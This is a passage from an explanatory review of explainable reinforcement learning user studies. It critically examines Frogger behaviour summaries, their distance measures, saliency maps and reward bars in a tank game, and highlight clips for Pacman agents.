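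- Value is the future reward the agent expects, rescaled to the range found across all its recorded play.
- Confidence is 1 minus twice the evenness of the action probabilities. The frog that moves up 70 per cent of the time would score about −0.36, and one that always moves up would score 1.
- Goal conduciveness measures how quickly the expected reward is rising or falling.
- Incongruity measures how far the latest reward and the new state's value differ from what the agent expected one step earlier.
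- Riskiness is the gap between the best and worst actions, as in HIGHLIGHTS. For agents that learn action probabilities directly, it is the gap between the two most likely actions.
- Stochasticity measures how much the result of the same action in the same state is likely to vary.
- Familiarity measures how closely several separately trained models agree about what will happen next. They tend to disagree in situations the agent has rarely explored, so this does much of the work that visit counts did in Frogger.

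Most agents provide the data for only some of these seven. In the 2023 experiments, only the agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, provided the data for all of them. One of the other two agents played Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and the other played a custom battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of each agent and looked for patterns in the scores.

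Some of the patterns made sense. Hopper's confidence in controlling its foot joint increased as it prepared to jump and decreased in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. In Breakout, the researchers grouped the runs by their interestingness scores, without using game scores or remaining lives. One group of 190 runs contained late stages of the game, when the agent had few bricks left to hit but lost its last lives before clearing them.

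Sequeira and Gervasio came closest to recommending an adjustment in their StarCraft example. The agent was usually very confident when using its aircraft, but its confidence suddenly dropped in one battle. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the main target as the agent's ground units began to attack enemy troops. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest changing the reward function so that ground units avoid fighting when aircraft are available. They don't report trying this, and the suggestion is based on a plausible reading of one episode.

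They tested the toolkit computationally, without a user study, and called the experiments a necessary first step. This meant that they were interpreting scores they had designed themselves. They deliberately trained the agents to play suboptimally but didn't plant specific faults as they had in Frogger, so they had no known answer to check a diagnosis against. The toolkit is also meant for experts who design agents, so even a successful test with them would be weak evidence about the general public, who took part in the Frogger study.

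No later user test of IxDRL or of the original interestingness elements seems to have been published, although other researchers have reused the Frogger set-up. *I Don't Think So* used it to train three agents, including one that was worse at detecting oncoming cars. For each pair of agents, its 74 participants chose the better one after watching either HIGHLIGHTS videos or videos of moments when the two would act differently. Those who saw the disagreements chose correctly more often for all three pairs. Participants did not have to decide whether the agent with poor vision needed help or work out what was wrong with it.

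In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) also used Frogger while developing the search tool that students later used to look for a planted fault. They noticed that their agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason, and gave this as an example of behavior a user might want to investigate. But they used Frogger only in pilot studies and ran both main experiments on the highway task, which they considered more realistic.

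## The Frogger study: what viewers judged rightly and wrongly

For each type of summary, Sequeira and Gervasio pooled the answers of the 36 to 50 people who saw it and measured how far the pooled answers were from the agent's record in its 2,000 test games. They did not mark individual answers right or wrong. The distance ranges from 0, when the answers match the record, to 1, when they differ from it almost as much as possible. The researchers used two formulas to calculate it, and a few of the study's most striking numbers are due more to the formulas than to what viewers thought.

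### Two ways to measure the gap

For the questions about regions, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares. One set comes from the percentage of viewers who ticked each region, and the other from the agent's deaths or playing time there. The formula, as it appears in *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017), is

D(P, Q) = S((P + Q)/2) − ½S(P) − ½S(Q)

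where S is the entropy of a set of shares, −Σ p log₂ p. Suppose 70 per cent of an agent's deaths happen in the river and 30 per cent on the road. If viewers divide their ticks evenly between the two, the divergence is 0.03. If they get the shares backwards, it is 0.12. It rises to 0.49 if they all tick only the road, and to 1 if they all tick only the grass, where this agent never dies.

*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that the square root of the divergence is a true metric but the divergence itself is not, so Sequeira and Gervasio overstate slightly when they call it "essentially a distance metric". For example, an all-river answer and an all-road answer are 1 apart, yet each is only 0.31 from an even split, which a true metric would not allow. A divergence of 0.6 is therefore a bigger error than 0.3, but not necessarily one twice as big.

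For the ratings of level and help, the researchers used the Hellinger distance. They rescaled the ratings and the game results to run from 0 to 1, then treated each as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean *m* and a standard deviation *σ*. *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance* (2020) gives the formula for two such curves:

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

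The square-root term depends on the spreads of the two curves, and the exponential term depends mainly on the difference between their averages. When both standard deviations are 0.25, H is 0 if the averages agree, 0.34 if the viewers' average is one point too high on the five-point scale, and 0.63 if it is two points too high.

### Does this player need help?

The table gives the Hellinger distances for two of the three agents. It omits Fear-water, whose distances were all 0.98 or 0.99 for a reason largely unrelated to the viewers.

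| Summary | Help: Optimized | Help: High-vision | Level: Optimized | Level: High-vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Min | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Cert | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Uncert | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Freq | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Infreq | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Max-Min | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cert-Uncert | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
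| Freq-Infreq | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Seq | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

On the help question, viewers came closest to the Optimized agent's record when they saw certain and uncertain moments together, or common and rare ones together. Both pairs scored 0.04 (lower is closer), compared with 0.31 for maxima alone and 0.40 for minima alone. The certain-uncertain pair did well even though neither half did well alone (0.41 and 0.37). Rare moments alone did nearly as well as the pairs, at 0.11.

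The gains for High-vision were smaller. The certain-uncertain pair scored 0.20, the same as uncertain moments alone. Still, for both agents, each of the three pairs scored at least as high as the better of its two parts alone. This is the study's best evidence in favor of showing people more than one aspect of an agent.

The correct answer for each agent was based on how many lives it lost. Optimized, the best of the three agents, lost about 1.7 of its three lives per game. If the researchers rescaled lives lost from a range of 0 to 3, that becomes 0.58, which corresponds to a rating of about 3.3 out of 5. The correct response to the statement that Optimized needed help would therefore be a little above "neither agree nor disagree". A viewer who strongly disagreed because Optimized was the best of the three would have been reasonable, but would have moved the group away from the correct answer.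 The matching ratings would be about 3.9 for High-vision and 5 for Fear-water.

### How far could it get?

Pairing helped less with the question about reaching advanced levels. For Optimized, the pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.35, slightly worse than maxima alone at 0.27 (lower is better). Adding clips from the opposite extreme made viewers' judgement of High-vision worse. The pairs scored 0.71 to 0.73, while minima, uncertain moments and common moments each scored around 0.5 alone.

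The worst summaries for High-vision were maxima, certain moments, rare moments and the single sequence, all above 0.9. High-vision's maxima and certain moments were much like those of the Optimized agent, whose maxima showed a frog on a log facing a lilypad. A frog that has got that far looks like a good player. Those clips did not show how many moves High-vision had wasted on the road, so viewers probably overestimated it.

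Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that it is important to show an agent in difficulty. The High-vision results support this, but some of their other evidence is weaker. They note that minima and uncertain moments produced the most statistically significant differences from other summaries in the level and help ratings. Those tests compare viewers' answers with other viewers' answers, not with the agent's record, so a summary can differ significantly from the others because it is misleading. Minima misled viewers about the Optimized agent's level, with the largest distance of all eleven summaries (0.56). The researchers themselves say that viewers seem to have underestimated this agent after watching minima or uncertain moments.

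### Where the players spend time and die

The answers about regions depended heavily on where the chosen moments happened to occur. High-vision spent most of its time on the road because it kept waiting for distant cars. Its uncertain moments also tended to occur there, near the left edge of the screen, where it couldn't see cars about to enter. Viewers who saw clips of these uncertain moments judged its use of time almost perfectly (0.04), while those who saw maxima or certain moments, which mostly take place on the river, did very badly (0.70 for both).

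The same mechanism could also make a summary misleading. Optimized lost most of its lives in the river, and viewers who saw only one kind of clip (maxima, certain moments, common moments or rare moments) judged correctly where it needed practice, with divergences of 0.02 or less. But its most uncertain situations were on the road, where cars trapped it near the borders, and its minima included the start of each new frog's journey. The divergence was 0.35 when viewers saw certain and uncertain moments together and 0.47 when they saw maxima and minima together, in both cases higher than for either kind of clip alone. The uncertain moments and minima probably drew viewers' attention to the road.

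Common and rare moments worked better as a pair. For the practice question, the pair scored 0.01 for Optimized, 0.04 for High-vision and 0.44 for Fear-water, the lowest score of any summary for that last agent. Sequeira and Gervasio single out frequency as the dimension with good overall results. The pair was less successful at showing where Fear-water spent its time, scoring 0.50 compared with 0.07 for common moments alone.

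Across the two region questions, we can compare a pair with its two halves in 18 cases. The pair did better than both halves in six cases, as well as the better half in two, better than only one half in seven and worse than both in three. So in 12 of the 18 cases, a viewer who knew which half to watch would have done as well or better with that half alone.

### Ranking the three players

Participants saw the three agents side by side, so their rating of one agent may have depended on how the others looked. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore also compared the agents' relative ratings with their relative performance, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

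| Summary | Help | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Min | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Max-Min | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Cert | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Uncert | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cert-Uncert | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Freq | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Infreq | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Freq-Infreq | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Seq | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| All | 0.24 | 0.52 |

In the frequency results, common moments gave a near-perfect match on level and a very poor one on help, while rare moments did the reverse. This is odd, because we would expect people who correctly see which player can get furthest to have a fair idea of which needs the most help. The researchers trace the error on help to the ratings of High-vision and Fear-water, so viewers may have thought High-vision needed the most help. This is understandable if they repeatedly saw its frog hesitate on the road.

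Combining common and rare moments reduced both divergences to 0.06. No paired summary exceeded 0.23 on either question, whereas single-aspect summaries reached 0.92 and 0.73. However, the summary showing only moments of certainty stayed at or below 0.09 on both questions, better than two of the three pairs, and the single sequence stayed at or below 0.12.

Pairing therefore mainly protected viewers from large errors and was not always the most accurate choice. This protection is useful in practice because someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong with an agent can't tell which single aspect would be safe to look at. For example, viewers ranked the agents well from certain moments but got a very poor idea of High-vision's level and of where it spent its time.

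### One clip of everything

Including all six aspects in one summary did not reliably help viewers. The All summary, which had one clip of each type, scored 0.52 (lower is better) when viewers ranked the agents by level, worse than every other summary except rare moments. It also did poorly on High-vision's level (0.75) and on where Fear-water needed practice (0.61), but its 0.09 for the help that Optimized needed was among the best results in the study.

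Viewers of the All summary were also the least confident in their answers, and viewers of the single sequence were the most confident. The difference between these two groups was the largest in the study (p = 0.00075). This finding is tentative because the overall test of whether summary type affected confidence gave p = 0.047, and the researchers required p < 0.01 for their other tests.

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety of moments may have confused viewers, and that viewers may have underestimated the agent because half of the clips showed it in rare or difficult situations. The second explanation is hard to accept on its own, because half of the clips in every paired summary also showed such situations, and the pairs did fairly well. Confusion is more plausible, and some participants in a study of saliency maps and reward bars also found a combined explanation overwhelming.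 But the All summary was also 50 per cent longer than the others and had only one example of each type, so we can't tell whether the problem was the number of aspects, the length or the lack of repetition.

The paper's abstract says that the diversity of aspects is "crucial" for understanding an agent's strengths and limitations. Its conclusion is more careful, saying that no single technique worked for every agent, that different agents may need different combinations, and that combining many types in one video can confuse people. The conclusion fits the results much better than the abstract does. On this evidence, some contrast between moments helps, but adding more kinds of moment can cancel the benefit.

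### Why Fear-water's distances were always near 1

Sequeira and Gervasio do not discuss the problems in this part and the next. They follow from the published formulas and figures.

Fear-water had the same result in every test game, so the standard deviations of its help and level figures are 0. If one of the standard deviations in the Hellinger formula is 0, the square root is 0, which makes everything after the minus sign 0, so H is 1 whatever the averages are.

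To see how quickly this happens, suppose that the viewers' average rating is exactly right and that the standard deviation of their ratings is 0.25. The distance then depends only on the spread of the game results:

| Standard deviation of game results | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 |

Of the 22 published distances for Fear-water, 21 were 0.99 and one was 0.98. They probably fell just short of 1 because the calculation used a tiny positive number in place of zero. R Documentation's *hellingerpar {dad}*, the manual page for a function that computes the distance between two normal curves, warns about the result when one variance is zero.

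So as long as viewers disagreed with one another at all, Fear-water's distance would be close to 1, whether they recognised that it was hopeless or thought it was excellent. Sequeira and Gervasio cite these distances as part of their evidence that Fear-water's behaviour was too limited for any summary to bring out. A separate test supports that idea better, because the type of summary had only a small effect on ratings of Fear-water (effect size 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.32 to 0.40 for the other two agents. But that test shows only that viewers gave similar ratings whichever summary they saw, not whether those ratings were correct.

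A milder version of the problem affects the other agents. Ratings vary because viewers disagree, while game results vary because the agent does better in some games than in others, so there is no reason for the two spreads to match. If everyone who watched Optimized had chosen the same sensible rating, the ratings would have had no spread and the distance would have been 1. To produce a distance as low as 0.04, viewers had to be right on average and also disagree by about the right amount.

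### Deaths as a measure of what needs practice

The practice measure ignores lives lost to the move limit, so it counts only 1,299 of High-vision's 4,326 lost lives. Cars caused 888 of these and the river caused 411, so the road still comes out as the main place for improvement. That answer is sensible, but it is based on cars hitting the frog, and viewers who ticked the road because the frog dithered there got credit too. The measure can't separate people who noticed High-vision's excessive caution from people who thought it was careless.

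For Fear-water, which never died in the river, the measure can rank viewers in the wrong order. If one group worked out that the frog was avoiding the water and ticked only the river, their answers would not overlap with the pattern of deaths, so their divergence would be close to 1. A second group that ticked only the places where cars hit the frog could score close to 0 while missing the fault.

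In their discussion, Sequeira and Gervasio say viewers wrongly thought Fear-water needed practice everywhere, "when in fact it has the most difficulty in jumping onto logs". By that standard, the river is the right answer, but their ground truth gives it no weight. The published divergences for this question, which run from 0.44 to 0.80, therefore don't measure whether viewers recognised what was wrong. The type of summary made no significant difference to how many people ticked the river for this agent, so no set of clips was clearly better at drawing attention to the fault.

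The rankings have a different weakness, as the calculation may exaggerate small differences. Before comparing the agents, the researchers converted the average ratings and game results into Boltzmann distributions, which give each agent a weight of e raised to the power of its score. The result therefore depends on the scale of the scores. Average ratings of 3.5 and 3.3 give weights in a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, but multiplying the ratings by 20 first would raise the ratio to about 55 to 1.

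The paper does not report what scale it used, but it must have stretched the scores somewhat, because rare moments scored 0.92 and the most extreme answers possible would produce a divergence of only about 0.82 with the raw ratings and levels. The more the scores are stretched, the more the measure depends on whether viewers put the right agent first. A divergence of 0.92 might therefore mean that viewers badly misjudged the agents, or that they narrowly preferred the wrong one. Some of the large errors that pairing avoided may have been narrow misjudgments, so the contrast between single and paired summaries is less dramatic than it looks.

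### Comparisons the study did not make

The Frogger study did not compare its summaries with random clips or full episodes, which matters most for the paired summaries. A few random clips would also tend to mix good moments with bad ones, and they might have protected viewers from large errors just as well. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a later online study of whether people can tell if their feedback has improved an agent, did include random clips. People evaluated the agent more accurately when they saw clips chosen to show a salient contrast between the old and new policies than when they saw clips from random contexts or were in a control condition.

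Sequeira and Gervasio also never directly tested whether viewers of paired summaries were more accurate than viewers of single ones. They published 154 distances without margins of error, and an average of about 42 people judged each summary. The gap between 0.04 and 0.40 for the help that Optimized needed is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 0.04 for the best pairs and 0.11 for rare moments alone could easily be. The pairs they name as successful also change with the agent and the question, as we would expect if chance played some part.

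Their labels for good and bad results can guide the reader, but don't add evidence that a result is reliable either. The researchers chose the thresholds for the Hellinger distance "empirically for purposes of analysis", and describe those for the divergence as a way to isolate relevant results. The thresholds differ between comparisons. They mark a divergence of 0.51 as high for rankings, but leave 0.63 unmarked for regions.

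### What survives

The choice of clips strongly affected what viewers thought of the same agent, and the effect was substantial for Optimized and High-vision. This finding comes from comparing viewers' answers with one another, so it does not depend on either distance measure. The tests treat the ratings as independent even though each participant rated six summaries, so the exact significance levels are uncertain. However, effects this large are unlikely to disappear for that reason.

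There is also reasonable evidence that one-sided summaries can mislead viewers. Those who saw only bad moments underestimated the best agent, and those who saw only good ones probably overestimated High-vision. Showing both extremes of a dimension often corrected these errors on the help question.

Viewers could usually tell which agent most needed help. For seven of the eleven summaries, the divergence for ranking the agents by their need for help was 0.06 or less. A divergence this low means that viewers gave Fear-water their highest help ratings. Fear-water's lack of spread does not affect these rankings, because they use only averages. Viewers did not need to see several aspects to get this right, since three of those seven summaries showed a single aspect and another showed one sequence.

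Ranking Fear-water last still does not show whether High-vision, or even Optimized, needs adjustment. Viewers' confidence would not have helped much with that judgement either. It varied little between summaries, although accuracy varied a great deal, and it was highest for the single sequence, which scored 0.91 on High-vision's level.

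## Saliency maps and reward bars, alone and together

The Frogger clips showed what each player did but not why, and everyone in that study saw some kind of summary. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two explanations of why an agent acts as it does, saliency maps and reward bars. One group saw the maps, one the bars, one both and one neither. Their *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same experiment more fully.

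### The game and the four groups

The researchers built a strategy game so that everyone would consider the same few decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies, and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. A large fort offers more points than a small one but also does more damage to the tank.

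The participants were 124 students at Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course, but about half were engineering students and 78 per cent had played strategy games for at least ten hours. After a 20-minute tutorial, each worked through 14 decisions by the same agent. For each decision, they looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and explained their choice. They saw the agent's action and their group's explanation of it only afterwards, so an explanation could help them predict later decisions but not the one it explained.

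At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked.

### Reward bars

Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, proposed reward decomposition as a way to explain an agent's choices. The programmer labels each reward with a type, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each type *c*. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

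Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest total. The agent in the student experiment had six reward types, each with its own neural network. Here is an invented example with two possible targets:

| Reward type | Attack large fort | Attack small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 90 | 50 | +40 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −20 | −15 | −5 |
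| Friendly fort destroyed | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Town or city damaged | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Town or city destroyed | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | +10 |

The totals show only that the agent rates the large fort slightly higher. The separate values show that it predicts it will do more damage there, enough to outweigh a lower chance of destroying something and a little more harm to its own side.

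Erwig and colleagues also suggested shortening such an explanation by showing only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the example, one advantage of 40 is enough because the disadvantages add up to 30. The students saw the full version, with 24 bars on the screen, six for each of the four possible actions.

### Saliency maps made by changing one object at a time

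Instead of blurring or altering pixels, Anderson and colleagues changed whole game objects, so that each change would mean something to a player. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the current map and record one of the agent's estimates, such as the reward it expects for damaging enemy forts if it attacks a certain quadrant.
2. Change one property of one object. The program can turn a friend into an enemy, a large object into a small one or a city into a fort (or the reverse of each). It can also remove a tank, or raise and lower an object's health by 30 per cent.
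3. Give the altered map to the agent and record the new estimate. The size of the change is the object's saliency for that property: Δ = |Q_c(s′, a) − Q_c(s, a)|, where *s′* is the altered map.
4. Repeat this for every relevant object, then divide each result by the largest one found for that property and reward type in 16,855 games. Draw the results as colours, from black for no effect to white for the strongest.

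The result is five maps, for health, size, tanks, friend or enemy, and city or fort. Suppose that shrinking a large fort lowers an estimate from 90 to 30, and that the largest recorded change is 120. The fort's brightness on the size map is then 60/120, or 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the estimate had risen to 150. The map therefore shows that the fort's size affects the estimate, but not whether a larger fort raises or lowers it. The tutorial compared the maps to where the AI's eyeballs fall, which is easy to grasp but doesn't convey this limit.

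### How well people described the agent

The researchers scored the final descriptions with a rubric. Participants earned 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it maximises its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. They could earn a few extra points for subtler observations and lose up to 15 for a misconception, such as thinking that the agent tries to preserve itself. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, scored a fifth of the answers separately and agreed 90.2 per cent of the time. One of them then scored the rest.

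The four ideas describe what the designers wanted the agent to do, so a participant could score 100 by describing how the agent was meant to work, without noticing anything wrong with it. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of whether people understood the agent's general approach, but a poor measure of whether they could tell that it needed adjustment.

The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). The published figures imply a gap of about 23 points, nearly the value of one of the four basic ideas. When the researchers pooled the groups to test each explanation separately, the two groups that saw reward bars scored higher than the two that didn't (F = 6.45, p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result, which the researchers called marginally significant (F = 3.00, p = 0.086).

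Engineering students made up 59 per cent of the reward-bar group and 66 per cent of the combined group, compared with 39 per cent of each of the other groups. This difference probably doesn't explain the results, because being an engineering student was barely correlated with the score overall (0.08).

Gaming experience may have mattered more. Its correlation with the score was 0.44 in the group with no explanation and 0.31 in the saliency group, but −0.02 in the reward-bar group and −0.19 in the group that saw both. Reward bars may have given inexperienced players information that experienced ones could work out for themselves, though correlations from groups of about 30 people are imprecise.

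### Did both together beat reward bars alone?

Neither paper reports a test of whether adding saliency maps to reward bars made people's descriptions better. The 2020 abstract says that a combined explanation "was needed" for a statistically significant improvement over no explanation, but that doesn't show that the combination was better than reward bars alone. One group can fall just short of significance and another can pass it even if the two groups hardly differ.

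Suppose the average scores had been 40 with no explanation, 54 with reward bars and 63 with both. With group sizes and a spread of scores like those in the study, the comparisons would come out roughly as follows:

| Comparison | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both vs no explanation | 23 | 0.005 |
| Reward bars vs no explanation | 14 | 0.07 |
| Both vs reward bars | 9 | 0.25 |

Only the combination would differ significantly from no explanation, but there would be no good evidence that it was better than reward bars alone. The pooled test of saliency maps comes closest to testing whether it was, because it partly compares the combined group with the reward-bar group. But it also compares saliency maps alone with no explanation, and even with both comparisons pooled, the result was not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

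Participants' reasoning suggests that those in the combined group relied heavily on the reward bars. People often predicted the agent's action by imagining the explanation they would see next, for example by expecting a certain target to have the tallest bar. In the combined group, 91 per cent of these imagined explanations involved only reward bars, and just two people imagined both kinds.

The earlier *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found little benefit from saliency maps. People could match maps of important objects to the right scenes from Pacman, but they predicted the agent's behaviour no better with the maps than with plain screenshots.

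The results at decision 10 are some evidence on the other side. The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone in the reward-bar group predicted wrongly. A few people in the combined group predicted correctly, and one of them reasoned from both the expected reward and the tank's own health. But the combined group as a whole did no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

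### The fault that eight people noticed

The agent wrongly expected large penalties for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, though it almost never attacked a friend when it had another target. The researchers called this paranoia and described it as a kind of bug in the agent's value estimates.

Only eight of the 124 participants showed in their descriptions that they understood this, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of all eight coming from the two groups that saw bars would be about 0.3 per cent. The result is less surprising given that the fault lay in the excessive penalties, which the bars displayed directly. People in the other groups would have had to infer them from the agent's choice of targets.

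Of the 62 people in the two groups that saw the bars, about 87 per cent didn't mention the problem. Some may have noticed it without saying so, because they were asked to describe the agent's method, not its faults. The papers don't report how many of the eight who did mention it had also seen saliency maps. Both quote the same remark from one of the eight, but the 2019 paper attributes it to the reward-bar group and the 2020 paper to the combined group.

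Most of the other differences in what people noticed are weaker. Of the 46 people who said the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars, which is strong evidence that the bars helped convey the agent's objective. Of the 15 who mentioned that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. The maps may have helped people notice this, but the difference could easily be chance.

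The researchers did ask about faults directly. After each decision, participants answered two questions about any misbehaviour they had seen and how they noticed it. At the end, they said when the agent was likely to make a bad choice. Neither paper reports results for these questions, although Anderson and colleagues accept that an explanation has helped if people find more misbehaviour with it than without it. The answers would have been much better evidence than the description scores of whether people could tell that the agent needed adjustment. Members of the team later made finding an agent's bugs the main task in Khanna, Dodge and colleagues' *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*.

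### How training caused the fault

The agent learned with SARSA, a method that updates its estimates from the actions it actually takes. After each move, it adjusts the value for each reward type:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_c(s, a) + α · [R_c(s, a) + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here *R_c* is the immediate reward of that type, *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action the agent takes there. The learning rate α, which controls how far each experience moves the estimate, was 0.1, and the discount factor γ was 0.9.

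The problem comes from *a′*. An agent in training has to try some actions at random to find out what they lead to. This agent did so 90 per cent of the time at first and 10 per cent by the end. Some of those random moves were attacks on friends, so the agent learned, correctly, that it would go on to harm them. The random moves stopped after training, but the estimates still included the harm expected from them.

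To estimate roughly how large this loss can become, suppose that half the objects on every map are friends and that attacking one loses 100 points. An agent that acts randomly 10 per cent of the time will attack a friend in 5 per cent of its decisions, losing an average of 5 points per decision. Over an endless game, the discounted future loss is 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 45 points. An attack on an enemy would therefore have a bar of −45 for harm that the trained agent would never do.

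Real games end when the tank dies, so the actual figure would be smaller, and a longer life brings more of these imaginary losses. The participant whose description scored highest worked out that the agent had come to treat its own destruction as worth points, because it gave so much weight to the damage it might do to its allies.

Someone could spot the fault without knowing how to fix it. The better repair is to change the training method, as Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, but a person who saw an enormous bar for harming friends would naturally suggest a smaller penalty in the reward function. Changing the training method takes more than reducing the number of random moves, because the agent must try actions it wouldn't normally choose in order to estimate their values accurately.

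Their alternative replaces *a′* in the update with the action that has the highest total value in the next state, whatever the agent does there. They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, this method eventually produces correct values for each reward type. SARSA doesn't always cause serious errors, though. In a small grid world with cliffs and treasure, a neural-network version of SARSA also learned almost exactly the right values.

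### More effort and some worse predictions

Participants rated how demanding the task was on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Those who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). This shows that the bars themselves increased mental demand, rather than the combination of the two explanations.

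The time results are better evidence that combining the explanations has a drawback. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* added the extra time pressure reported by the saliency group to that reported by the reward-bar group, and found that the combined group felt more rushed than this sum would predict (p = 0.015). The combined group's delay at every decision was also longer than the other two groups' delays added together, and its members accounted for 63 per cent of the cases in which someone ran out of time.

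However, the combined group had up to four rows of saliency maps to examine, while the saliency group had one. As with the all-in-one Frogger summary, participants who saw more kinds of information also had more material to get through, so we can't tell how much of the extra burden came from having to connect two kinds of explanation.

At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the combined group also made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. At decision 6, one participant with no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant in the combined group tried to work out which properties the agent considered first, added that it attacks enemies with more health, and chose the wrong target.

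Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload, which is plausible, but a mismatch between the rubric and decision 6 could also explain it. The rubric gave credit for saying that the agent generally prefers healthier targets, and decision 6 was an exception. The person who predicted wrongly had stated a rule that would have earned points in the final description, while the person who predicted correctly had relied on the opposite idea. A wrong prediction at decision 6 therefore doesn't necessarily show a worse understanding of the agent.

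The pattern could also be partly due to chance. If the four groups finished in a random order at each decision, the combined group would come last and the no-explanation group first about once in 12 decisions. The chance of this happening at least three times in 14 decisions would be roughly one in ten.

Elsewhere the bars appeared to help. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. Most people expected it to defend the city. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups that saw reward bars predicted more accurately than either group that didn't. The bars probably showed little to gain from attacking a tank, because none of the six reward types was for damaging or destroying one.

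Each group did best on more than one of the 14 decisions, and no group improved with practice. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues later wrote in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that reward bars had helped people's predictions more than saliency maps had. But the 2020 paper says it remains unclear whether the bars definitely helped.

The scoring may also have hidden some of what participants understood. In the example with two forts, a person who chose the small one would have been only 10 points away from the agent's preference, but would have scored zero, the same as someone who expected an attack on a friend. Marking such predictions right or wrong is the obvious approach, and Panda, Das and colleagues (2024), including two of the original study's researchers, have since examined how they should be scored.

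### Explanations on demand

At four decisions (2, 3, 5 and 13), at least 75 per cent of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues argue that explanations may hinder people in such easy situations. But a situation that is easy for one person may be hard for another, so they propose letting people ask for explanations when they want them. People could also choose the kind they need, instead of seeing 24 bars and several rows of maps every time.

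The proposal fits the evidence about time pressure, but the experiment did not test it. It would work only if people know when they need help, and some of the wrong predictions suggest they may not. At decision 4, 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly, and many gave sensible-sounding reasons for expecting an attack on the enemy tank, such as its low health or the threat it posed. Someone who found those reasons convincing might see no need for an explanation. The researchers left out a confidence question to save time, so we can't tell from their data whether the people who were wrong felt unsure.

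## Behaviour summaries combined with explanations of single decisions

In the tank experiment, everyone saw explanations of the same 14 decisions. A local explanation covers a single decision, so someone has to choose which decision to explain. Huber and colleagues argue that this choice may strongly affect what people understand. Their Pacman study therefore separately varied which moments people saw and whether a saliency map came with them. Two later studies paired an overview of an agent's behaviour with reward bars or with estimates of risk. The tank experiment left open whether two kinds of explanation together work better than the more useful one alone, and all three studies are relevant to that question.

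### Highlights with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues divided their online participants into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and two watched clips of random moments, which tend to show common situations. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map, drawn in green over the gameplay. Each summary had five clips of about three seconds.

The three agents had different reward functions. The regular agent earned the normal game score. The power-pill agent earned points only for eating power pills, which briefly turn the ghosts blue and edible. The fear-ghosts agent earned the normal score but received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

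Participants first described each agent's strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it, choosing up to three from a list of six. Two researchers who had trained the agents wrote the scoring rules in advance. For the power-pill agent, participants gained a point for choosing power pills or Pacman itself and lost a point for choosing anything else. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf.

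| Measure | Random clips | Random clips and maps | Highlights | Highlights and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
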